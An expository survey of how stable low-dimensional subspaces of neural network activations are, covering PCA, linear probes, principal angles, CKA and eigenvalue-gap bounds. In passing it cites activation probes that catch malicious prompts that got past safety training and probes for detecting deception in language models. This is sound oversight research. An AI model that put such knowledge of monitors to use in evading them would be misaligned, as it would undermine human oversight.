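# Robustness of Low-Dimensional Representation Subspaces in Neural Networks

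## What is a representation subspace, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a long vector of numbers. A representation subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a few directions in the space of these vectors. Such subspaces interest researchers because a handful of directions, out of thousands, is often enough to tell whether a film review is favourable or a request is malicious. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) applied the general idea by training a small classifier on the vectors in a language model's last layer. The classifier substantially raised refusal rates on malicious prompts that had got past both the model's safety training and external text filters.

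A guard of that kind is of little use if a misspelling can change the vector enough that the guard fails, or if it works only on prompts similar to those in its training set. Intuitively, a few well-chosen directions should be more stable than the whole vector, because rewording a prompt changes the vector in many ways unrelated to the property in question. But that stability could come from using few directions or from using the right ones, and only a comparison with randomly chosen directions can distinguish the two explanations.

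### Activations, directions and subspaces

Each layer of a neural network takes the vector from the layer before and computes a new one. This new vector is the input's *activation* at that layer. Language models handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so they compute one activation per token at every layer. All the possible activations at a layer make up the *full activation space*, which has d dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, d is 4,096.

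Most language models are transformers, and a transformer's layers add to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the *residual stream*. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, give a formula for the update that amounts to two additions, one after the other:

$$y = x + A, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = y + F(y)$$

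$x$ is the activation that enters the layer, and $x_{\text{next}}$ is the one that leaves it. $A$ is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $F$ is the feed-forward step, which works on one token at a time. Because each layer adds to $x$, what it contributes along a direction remains in later layers unless one of them cancels it, so it makes sense to look for the same direction at several depths.

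A direction is a vector $v$ of length one, and the coordinate of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $v \cdot x$. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch formalize it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. Sentiment is a standard example. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* identifies a single direction, running from negative to positive, that captures most of the feature across a range of tasks.

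Some properties take more than one direction to represent. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are k perpendicular directions, written as unit vectors, then all their combinations form a *subspace* of k dimensions, with k usually far smaller than d. $V^\top x$ gives the k coordinates of the activation x in the subspace, and $VV^\top x$ is its *projection*, the part of the activation that lies inside the subspace. The rest lies in the *orthogonal complement*.

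For example, suppose a network with d = 3 reads a set of plain-text reviews, half about films and half about books, with equal numbers of favourable and hostile reviews for each. The first coordinate of the activation is +3 for a favourable review and −3 for a hostile one. The second is +2 for a film and −2 for a book. The third depends on formatting, and is 0 for plain text and 5 for text in capitals. A favourable film review from this set then has the activation (3, 2, 0). The plane containing the first two axes is a subspace with k = 2, and projecting onto it means deleting the third coordinate.

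The axes of a real network aren't known in advance, so researchers have to find the directions from data. The most common method is to compute *principal components* (PCs), the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most, ranked by variance. For the toy reviews, the variance is 9 along the sentiment axis, 4 along the subject axis and zero along the formatting axis. The first PC is therefore sentiment, with 69% of the variance, and the second is subject, with the other 31%. Together they span the plane. The calculation uses no labels. If half the reviews had been in capitals, the formatting axis would have had a variance of 6.25, and subject would have been the third PC.

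The toy example is unrealistic in that its interesting directions coincide with single coordinates. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) tested whether this happens in two early language models, ELMo and BERT. Capturing a word's part of speech took at most ten directions, but doing as well with individual coordinates (neurons) took more than half of the coordinates in the vector.

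The other way to find directions uses labels. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that someone trains to read a property from activations. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, give a typical recipe, which they applied to 25 models. At each layer they took the activation at a target word, stacked the training activations as rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as a matrix $Y$ with one column per class, and solved for the weights in one step:

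$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. For English, this probe recovered inflection (plural, past tense and so on) with accuracy near or above 0.9 at every layer.

Probes with two classes are usually scored by *AUROC*, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high score can be misleading. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about a probe that separates harmful from benign prompts, the AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of the model's training, when the network had learned almost nothing. The probe was probably relying on a few telltale words. Li and Subramani guarded against a related problem by training identical probes on random labels. For word identity, the probes did nearly as well on the random labels as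 on the real ones, so we can conclude little from their high accuracy in early layers.

### How concentrated are language model activations?

Some measurements suggest that activations fill only a small part of the full activation space, which would make it easy to justify working in a subspace. Lee and Vijayan tested six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters and d around 5,000. Each short prompt gave five worked examples of a task, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, followed by a query. They scaled every residual-stream activation to length one, centred the set and computed its PCs. Thirty PCs accounted for between 40 and 90 percent of the variance, depending on the model and the task.

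They also tested whether the models use these principal components. Along the best few components, a linear combination of the query's and the separator's coordinates predicted the answer's coordinate with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.65 and 0.99. When they shuffled the answers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.01. Pushing the last separator token along the three best components changed the model's answer in at least 70% of trials in eleven of twelve combinations of model and task. An equally large push along the three worst components changed it in at most 25% of trials.

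A property can also occupy few dimensions regardless of how the overall variance is distributed. Saglam and colleagues compared activations for six scientific topics in 11 models and found that topic information sat in low-dimensional subspaces where a linear boundary separates the topics, more cleanly in deeper layers. Hernandez and Andreas tested whether such compactness is a general feature of the vectors by giving words arbitrary labels instead of real parts of speech. Their probes then needed between 26 and 256 dimensions, so the compactness was specific to the grammar. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, decoded relations between entities (what is left of what, who is whose mother) from a subspace of Llama's activations. Adding dimensions to the probe soon stopped helping, and scores were close to zero in a randomly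 initialised copy of the network.

On ordinary text, though, the residual stream as a whole appears high-dimensional. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and computed their effective rank. This is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, and it measures how many dimensions the activations actually use. The effective rank was about 90% of d for the residual stream and about 60% for the attention outputs. When they rebuilt the activations from their leading components, they needed 96.9% of the dimensions to recover 99% of the model's predictive performance.

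Part of the gap between this result and Lee and Vijayan's comes from how effective rank is calculated. Singular values are square roots of variances, so a direction with a hundredth of the top variance still has a tenth of the top direction's weight in the effective rank. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference in text. A few hundred prompts built on one template repeat the same tokens in the same positions, so their activations should cluster more tightly than activations from general web text.

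A very small number of tokens can produce nearly all the concentration of variance. Transformers develop *massive activations*, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these put between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models on the first PC. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first token of each text, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Li and Subramani's measurements, taken at target words, are consistent with this. Dimensionality declined smoothly with depth in Llama but collapsed suddenly in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where the smaller Qwen model also had coordinates as large as 8,000. A statement like "90% of the variance lies in k dimensions" is therefore hard to interpret without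 knowing which tokens were included.

A direction's variance also doesn't show how much it matters to the model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the residual-stream variance after an early layer. He then projected the middle layers' activations onto their top principal components and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

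| PCs kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Removing the last tenth of a percent of the variance can cripple a model. Having most of the variance in a few directions is not a sign of learning either. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) compares fully trained transformers with ones whose inner weights stay random, and finds that the random ones have more concentrated activations on language modelling.

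These results suggest that a few directions often capture a particular property, or much of the variance on a narrow set of prompts, but that the model as a whole uses nearly all of its available dimensions. A small subspace can be enough for one task but can't replace the full activation in general, and the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones to keep.

### Three meanings of "stable"

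Inputs can change in two ways. An *input perturbation* alters one input, for instance through a typo or a paraphrase, without changing the property of interest. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the population of inputs used to fit a subspace or probe and the population it is later applied to. Researchers who call a subspace stable under these changes may be making any of three claims.

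**Stable coordinates.** A given input's coordinates in a fixed subspace barely move when the input changes. The natural measure is relative displacement,

$$\frac{\lVert V^\top (x' - x) \rVert}{\lVert V^\top x \rVert}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the activations before and after. Suppose that putting the favourable film review in capitals moves its activation from (3, 2, 0) to (2.9, 2, 5). In the full space the relative displacement is 1.39, since the activation has moved further than its own original length. In the plane it is 0.03.

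If every activation shares a large constant component along some direction in the subspace, that component inflates the denominator and makes the ratio small, even when rewording changes everything else. Massive activations can have this effect because their values are often nearly the same for every input. Dividing the displacement by the typical distance between the activations of two unrelated inputs avoids the problem.

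A subspace is **reproducible** if estimating it again on new data gives nearly the same subspace. This is measured by the *principal angles* between the old subspace and the new one. The smallest is the angle between the unit vector $u$ in one subspace and the unit vector $w$ in the other that point most nearly the same way. Each later angle is between the best-aligned pair among the directions perpendicular to all the vectors already chosen, until no dimensions are left.

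In practice, the angles are computed from singular values rather than by a search. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then $u = Q_1 a$ and $w = Q_2 b$ for some unit vectors $a$ and $b$, and the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $w$ is $a^\top Q_1^\top Q_2\, b$. By a standard result, the largest value of this expression is the largest singular value of the small matrix $Q_1^\top Q_2$. The remaining singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles, as *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives in full. All the angles are zero when two subspaces of equal dimension coincide, and all are 90° when the subspaces are perpendicular.

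In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two low-dimensional subspaces are close to perpendicular. For random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d, so with k = 16 and d = 4,096 a typical angle is about 86°. An angle of 60° may look large, but it indicates far more overlap than chance. For this reason, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which uses principal angles to compare the subspaces behind different tasks in Llama, compares its results with those for 1,000 pairs of random subspaces.

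A subspace can be stable in the sense that it supports a **transferable probe**, one fitted in the subspace on old data that keeps working on new data without refitting. This is measured by how much the probe's AUROC drops. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so an AUROC of 1.0 stays at 1.0 if all the new inputs shift by the same amount along the probe's direction, even though a fixed cut-off between the classes may now put every input on the same side.

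Each of these can hold while the other two fail. The toy network shows how, starting each time from the plane fitted on plain-text reviews:

- *Capitals.* Half the new reviews come in capitals, which hardly moves their coordinates in the plane. But formatting now varies more than subject does, so the top two PCs span a different plane. Suppose also that the probe's task was to pick out long reviews, and that it relied on the subject axis because the film reviews happened to be the long ones. In the new batch the book reviews are the long ones, and the probe gets every comparison backwards.
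- *Translation.* Translating the reviews reverses the sign of every coordinate. The plane is exactly the same plane, yet each review has moved to the opposite side of it, and a sentiment probe now ranks hostile reviews above favourable ones.
- *Preamble.* Someone puts a paragraph about cookery in front of every review, in capitals half the time, and the subject coordinate goes to 12 for all of them. The coordinates have moved a long way, and the re-estimated plane has swapped subject for formatting. A probe that reads the sentiment axis still works perfectly.

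| Change | Relative displacement in the plane | Largest principal angle | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | at most 0.03 | 90° | 1.0, then 0.0 (length) |
| Translation | 2.0 | 0° | 1.0, then 0.0 (sentiment) |
| Preamble | 2.8 to 3.9 | 90° | 1.0, then 1.0 (sentiment) |

The three claims are partly related. If a probe already works on a set of inputs, and rewording those inputs moves their coordinates by much less than the gap between the classes, the probe will still work on the reworded inputs. This guarantee does not extend to a new population, where coordinates may relate to labels differently, as they did for the long reviews. Evidence from paraphrases therefore applies only partly to distribution shift.

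### Comparing whole geometries: CKA and Shesha

Plenty of studies skip subspaces and compare entire sets of activations. The most popular tool is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). It takes the same n inputs in two conditions, say before and after rewording, and builds for each condition an n-by-n table of how similar every input is to every other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables once they have been centred. With activations as the rows of centred matrices $X$ and $Y$, and the dot product as the measure of similarity, it works out as

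$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert}$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists its chief properties: neither rotating the activations nor scaling them all by one factor changes it. The two conditions may differ in their number of dimensions, but the inputs must match one for one. Principal angles have no such requirement, which is why *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) prefers them for comparing tasks that share no data.

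CKA can mislead in both directions on questions about subspaces. Reversing the sign of every coordinate preserves all pairwise similarities, so the translated reviews score a perfect 1.0 even though the sentiment probe fails completely. CKA can also be low when a small subspace hasn't changed at all. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyzes two representations that carry an identical signal, one of which also carries strong irrelevant noise. With a k-dimensional signal and P inputs, their CKA across the full activation space is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/P}$, or about 0.05 for five dimensions and 2,000 inputs.

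*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) uses "stability" in yet another sense. Its score, Shesha, needs only one set of activations. It splits the d coordinates at random into two halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs within each half, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The score is the average of this correlation over 30 random splits. A score near 1 means that both halves rank the pairs of inputs by similarity in nearly the same order, and a score near 0 means that the two rankings are largely unrelated.

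Raju's clearest demonstration uses 200 synthetic inputs with 64 coordinates each, generated from five hidden variables that a random matrix mixes into all 64. Any half of the coordinates contains information about all five variables, and Shesha is 0.903. He then rotates the data to align its axes with its principal components. The distances between inputs stay the same, and CKA between the original and rotated versions is 1.000. Shesha drops to −0.008 because the rotation concentrates the five variables in a few coordinates, so a random split puts some of them in one half and the rest in the other.

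Something similar happens when Raju compresses real activations to their leading principal components, a common way to work in a subspace. With 300 components kept, the compressed language representations have a CKA of 0.993 with the originals, but Shesha falls from 0.761 to −0.098. The change of axes can cause such a drop on its own. In a small example that Raju constructs, compression loses no information and Shesha still falls from 0.5 to −0.5. A drop in Shesha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that compression makes a representation fragile.

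The representation was stable as measured by CKA but not by Shesha, and both numbers are correct. A subspace is a set of vectors, and it stays the same set whichever axes are used to describe it. Rotating the data, the subspace and the probe together also leaves relative displacement, principal angles and the probe's AUROC unchanged. A fall in Shesha under rotation is therefore not evidence against stability in any of the three senses above. It does matter to someone who plans to drop or select individual coordinates. Raju trained probes on random halves of the coordinates of 170 vision models. After adjusting for how well each model suited the task, he found that higher Shesha was associated with steadier accuracy on five of six datasets.

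He also tested whether models with higher Shesha were more robust to changed inputs, measuring how much of their usefulness for classification they lost on corrupted versions of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between Shesha and this loss was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. On CIFAR-10 it was +0.26, meaning that models with higher Shesha tended to lose more.

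## Why would a small subspace move less than the full activation space?

A perturbation with no preferred direction is spread across all d dimensions of activation space, so very little of it falls in any small k-dimensional subspace. This is the usual reason for expecting a small subspace to be stable. The reduction only helps, however, if the subspace keeps most of the signal and the perturbation favours no direction. A random subspace loses as much signal as noise, and in at least one real image classifier, corruptions strongly favour a few directions.

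### Perturbations that favour no direction

Let $\delta = x' - x$ be a perturbation whose direction is uniformly random. The squares of its d coordinates add up to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, its energy. Since no axis is special, each coordinate has an expected square of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$, whichever perpendicular axes we use. If we pick axes whose first k span the subspace, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V^\top \delta\rVert^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

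With d = 4,096 and k = 16, the projection has on average 1/256 of the perturbation's energy and about 1/16 of its length. The projected length varies little between perturbations, with a standard deviation of about 18% of its mean.

Stability depends on how far the activation moves relative to the size of the signal, the part of the activation that varies with the property of interest. If a subspace keeps a share α of the signal's energy (its squared length) and a share β of the perturbation's, this relative displacement is multiplied by $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$. For example, suppose the subspace keeps 1/16 of the perturbation's length and 64% of the signal's energy, and so 0.8 of the signal's length. Relative displacement is then 1/16 divided by 0.8, or 1/12.8 of its value in the full space.

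| Case | α | β | Displacement relative to full space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen subspace, even perturbation | 0.64 | 1/256 | 1/12.8 |
| Random subspace, even perturbation | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1 |
| Chosen subspace, perturbation entirely inside it | 0.64 | 1 | 1.25 |

Projecting onto a random 16-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, 1/256 of any vector's energy. This shrinks the signal and the perturbation alike, so on average the perturbation is no smaller relative to the signal. The 12.8-fold improvement comes entirely from finding 16 directions that hold most of the signal. If the perturbation lies entirely within those directions, projection makes it larger relative to the signal, because it removes some of the signal but leaves the perturbation intact.

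By the same formula, a larger subspace can be worse than a smaller one, because adding a direction that carries no signal raises β without changing α. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) proves an equivalent result for random search steps confined to a subspace, where 10 dimensions containing 77% of the target vector do better than 32 dimensions containing all of it. In our setting, relative displacement would fall 11.3-fold with 32 dimensions containing all of the signal's energy, and 17.8-fold with 10 dimensions containing 77% of that energy.

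A decade ago, work on image classifiers used the same geometry to explain why networks that tolerate random noise fail under tiny, carefully designed changes. A linear classifier's decision depends on one direction, so k = 1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest worst-case perturbation to change that decision. For d = 4,096 that factor is 64, up to a constant. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases in between, where the perturbation is the worst one within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor drops to √(d/m), which is only 10 when m is 1% of d, so being able to choose the perturbation within even a small subspace removes most of the protection.

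### Corruptions in a real network

A perturbation can move an activation in the wrong direction even if nobody designed it to. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) trained image classifiers to sort photographs of blood cells into eight types. They corrupted the test photographs in 11 ways, including blur and lighting changes, at five levels of severity, and measured how each corruption moved the 512-dimensional activation in the second-to-last layer.

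Under standard training, 11 of the 512 directions accounted for 90% of the corruptions' energy, whereas an even spread would have required about 461. Worse, 61% of the energy fell inside the signal subspace, the span of the directions that covary with cell type. This subspace has at most eight dimensions, one for each type, so its share under an even spread would have been at most 1.6%. Even if projecting onto it kept the entire signal, relative displacement would fall by only about 22%, compared with the eightfold reduction expected from the k/d argument.

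Kirti and Zylberberg reduced the share of corruption energy inside the signal subspace to 16% by adding a training penalty on variation along the class directions that the classes don't explain. That share is still ten times what an even spread would give. The corruptions now took up more directions, with 90% of their energy in 33 instead of 11, but most of those directions no longer mattered to the classifier. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, with almost no change on clean ones.

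They also tried deleting the directions along which corruption moved activations most, which they estimated on separate validation images. In the specially trained networks, deleting ten directions raised accuracy from 60.9% to 69.3%. In the ordinary networks, deleting such directions lowered accuracy, and each further deletion lowered it more. When nuisance and signal occupy the same directions, projecting out the nuisance also removes the signal. These results show that an even spread is not a safe default assumption, though the exact percentages may not carry over to language models because they come from three training runs per condition on one architecture.

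More training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived the error of a simple linear readout from the geometry of the activations. Some of the error disappears as the training set grows, but the part due to noise along the signal directions does not. If different signals don't interfere with each other, the error that remains with unlimited data is

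$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where s grows as the noise along the signal directions shrinks. At s = 1 the readout is wrong 25% of the time, and at s = 10 about 10% of the time.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes a similar formula for the error in learning new categories from a handful of examples. The error again rises with the overlap between the signal direction and the directions in which a category's own members vary, and the overlap for the category being tested doesn't average out with more examples. Noise that occupies more dimensions causes less error. The formula closely matched the measured errors for image networks and for recordings from monkey visual cortex.

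Both theories assume a crude readout that points from the average of one class towards the average of the other and ignores the noise, whereas a better readout can tilt away from noisy directions.

### Dividing signal by nuisance

How far should it tilt? Let A be the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary with the property of interest, and B the one that describes how they vary for every other reason. Along a direction v, the signal variance is $v^\top A v$ and the nuisance variance is $v^\top B v$. A direction is useful when the ratio

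$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top A v}{v^\top B v}$$

is large. Having a lot of signal is not enough if the nuisance variance is larger still, and a direction with modest signal can be excellent if almost nothing else moves it.

To find the best direction, note that making v longer or shorter leaves the ratio unchanged. We can therefore fix $v^\top B v = 1$ and maximise $v^\top A v$. Setting the derivative of $v^\top A v - \lambda(v^\top B v - 1)$ to zero gives

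$$A v = \lambda B v$$

This is a *generalised eigenvalue problem*. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ shows that λ equals the ratio, so the k best directions are the k solutions with the largest λ. *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) gives the derivation and its best-known application, Fisher discriminant analysis. In that application, A is the variation between class averages and B is the variation within classes.

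Ordinary PCA solves $S v = \lambda v$, where S is the covariance of all the activations. This equation has the same form, but with the identity matrix in place of B, which amounts to assuming that nuisance variance is equal in every direction. Total variance is the sum of the variance between classes (A) and the variance within them (B), so S = A + B. PCA therefore ranks directions by signal plus nuisance, but we want to rank them by signal divided by nuisance.

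A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose activations have two coordinates and only the first varies with the property, with a signal variance of 1. The nuisance variances are 1 and 2, and the nuisance in the two coordinates is correlated, with covariance 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Direction | Signal variance | Nuisance variance | Sum | Ratio |
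|---|---|---|---|---|
| First PC, (1, 1)/√2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Second PC, (1, −1)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First coordinate, (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Best direction, (2, −1)/√5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The first PC has the worst ratio in the table. The best direction uses the second coordinate, even though that coordinate contains no information about the property. The second coordinate reflects the nuisance that contaminates the first, so subtracting half of it from the first cancels some of the contamination. Deleting the second coordinate would halve the best achievable ratio.

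Trained networks also give some features far more variance than others for reasons that have little to do with how important the features are. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that is linear and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and used them in the same way, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard one for about 5%. This is partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to get more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A subspace made of the top few PCs would have kept the easy feature and could well have lost the hard one.

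Pooling data from several sources doesn't solve the problem. *Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries et al., 2026) constructs an example in which PCA on the pooled data keeps directions that vary strongly in only some sources and misses one that matters in all of them.

Using the ratio instead requires estimating A and B, which takes labels or pairs of inputs that differ in known ways. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) estimates them from rewordings that change a prompt's meaning and rewordings that preserve it. With far fewer paraphrases than dimensions, the estimated nuisance variance is exactly zero in most directions, so the ratio there is infinite or undefined. The paper therefore adds a small constant ε to the nuisance variance in every direction. As ε grows, differences in nuisance variance matter less, and the method approaches ordinary PCA on the meaning-changing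 differences.

### What a restricted subspace does for a probe

None of this yet explains why a *probe* should benefit from a subspace. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, so it already reads a single direction, and a perturbation at right angles to w has no effect on its score. Nor does a probe trained inside a subspace do anything that a probe on the full activation couldn't. If its k weights are a, its score is

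$$a \cdot (V^\top x) + b = (Va) \cdot x + b$$

which is the score of a full-space probe with weights w = Va. Projecting the activations first removes plenty of noise, but the probe would have ignored all of it anyway. The only thing the restriction changes is which directions w the training procedure can arrive at.

A probe on 4,096 dimensions has 4,097 parameters, enough to separate any 4,097 activations in general position, whatever their labels. With 1,000 training prompts, it can therefore fit even random labels perfectly, and many different directions fit equally well. Some of these directions rely on quirks of the training prompts, such as a word that happened to appear mostly in the positive examples. A probe on 16 dimensions has only 17 parameters, so it can't rely on most such quirks.

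Restricting a probe to a subspace introduces *bias* when the direction the probe needs lies partly outside it, and no amount of training data will recover the missing part. The restriction also reduces *variance*, meaning that the probe's weights depend less on the particular training set. In least-squares regression, the error from fitting noise is roughly k/n times the noise variance, where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training examples. For n = 1,000, this error is about 1.6% of the noise variance with 16 dimensions and about 10% with 100. The best k is the point where adding another direction would increase the error from fitting noise as much as it would reduce the error from missing signal.

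Wang and Zhang measured this trade-off on three image networks in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026). They froze each network and trained probes on its activations for 5,000 images in ten categories, after deliberately mislabelling some of the images. They restricted each probe's activations to either the top PCs or an equal number of random directions, and tested the probe on correctly labelled images. These are the results with 40% of the training labels wrong:

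| Network | Accuracy with all dimensions | Accuracy with the best number of PCs | Gain from PCs (points) | Gain from random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.0% | 76.7% (about 40 PCs) | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16 | 60.4% | 73.2% (about 60 PCs) | 12.8 | 6.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.0% | 85.0% (about 60 PCs) | 36.0 | 27.0 |

More than half the gain came from having few directions, whichever ones they were. Random directions don't improve relative displacement, which is why a random subspace gained nothing in the earlier result, but using only a few of them reduces the number of adjustable weights. With so many wrong labels in the training set, any such reduction helps. The PCs did better still because they also kept the signal. In all three networks, the first 40 PCs held at least 98.5% of the variation between class averages.

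With correct labels the advantage disappeared, and using all or nearly all of the dimensions was best. On a harder task with 100 categories, using all the dimensions was still best with 20% of the labels wrong, and at 40% the gain from using fewer was under two points. Wang and Zhang also tested full-space probes whose penalty on large weights they had tuned on 1,000 correctly labelled images. These beat the best-tuned PCA probes in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.7 points. If the aim is only to prevent overfitting, a tuned weight penalty therefore works better than a subspace.

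Under distribution shift, though, a penalty that works well on the old data can leave weights that cause errors on the new data. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed regression on data with a few high-variance directions and many low-variance ones. Fitting all the dimensions leaves small, essentially random weights on the low-variance directions. These weights do little harm on similar data, because the inputs barely vary in those directions. But if new inputs vary as much in those directions as in the others, the random weights add much more error to the predictions.

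In one such case they proved that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, has an excess error that shrinks no faster than 1/√n, however strong the penalty. Regression on the top PCs sets the weights on the low-variance directions to exactly zero, and its excess error shrinks like 1/n. With 10,000 training examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give 1/100 for ridge regression and 1/10,000 for regression on the top PCs. The result depends on the true signal lying in the high-variance directions, and Lampinen's hard feature shows that we can't assume it does.

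Restricting a probe to a subspace also can't protect it from a misleading cue inside that subspace. The review-length probe failed this way when it relied on the subject axis, which was part of the plane. Random label errors are unlikely to line up with any one direction, but a spurious cue often has a strong direction, and PCA may well rank it near the top. Choosing the components is therefore harder than deciding how many to keep, even if a small number is enough. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) finds that 8 to 15 well-chosen components can suffice for detecting deception. Removing directions to exclude cues can also hurt the probe. In the error bound derived in *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025), each unnecessary removal raises the bound unless the removed direction was irrelevant to the stable predictor.

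### When is the subspace itself stable?

So far the subspace has been fixed. In practice someone estimates it from a finite set of activations, and a different set would give a different answer. The *Davis–Kahan theorem* limits how different. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the old activations and $\hat\Sigma$ that of the new ones, and let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the old PCs. In the convenient form that Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved, the principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ between the old and new top-k subspaces satisfy

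$$\sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1 + \dots + \sin^2\theta_k} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{k}\,\lVert\hat\Sigma - \Sigma\rVert}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}$$

The norm in the numerator is the largest change in variance along any single direction. The denominator is the *eigenvalue gap*, the drop in variance between the last component inside the subspace and the first one outside it.

Two dimensions are enough to see why the gap matters. Suppose the variances along the two axes are a and b, with a larger than b, and the new data introduce a covariance c between them. The top PC then rotates by an angle θ, where

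$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a - b}$$

Introducing a covariance of c = 0.5 rotates the top direction by 22.5° if the variances are 5 and 4 (tan 2θ = 1), but by only 4.7° if they are 10 and 4 (tan 2θ = 1/6). If the variances are equal, there is no preferred direction to begin with, and even a covariance of 0.001 puts the new top PC at 45° to the axes.

The theorem's bound is looser than these exact answers. For variances of 10 and 4, it allows a rotation of up to 9.6°, about twice the true figure, and for 5 and 4 it allows any rotation up to 90°. Yu and colleagues show with a similar example that the bound can be twice the true value even when the rotation is tiny, so a large bound doesn't prove that a subspace is unstable.

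The formula includes only the gap at the edge of the subspace. If the directions with variances 5 and 4 are both inside, they can rotate into each other without changing the subspace. Bai and colleagues state the exact condition for a top-k subspace to stay the same when the covariance changes. The new covariance must not mix directions inside the subspace with directions outside it, and every variance inside must remain larger than every variance outside. In the capitalised reviews, no directions mixed, but the plane changed because formatting came to vary more than subject did.

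In real activations, the gaps in variance between consecutive principal components (PCs) are often tiny. Wang and Zhang found that in ResNet-18 the first 60 PCs hold 70.8% of the variance and that reaching 90% takes 205, so the drop from one component to the next between the 61st and the 205th averages less than 0.01% of the total variance. If someone keeps 100 PCs, a slightly different sample could easily swap some components for others. This may be harmless if the components near the cut carry little signal, as seems to be the case in ResNet-18. It is a problem when a weak but important feature is near the cut.

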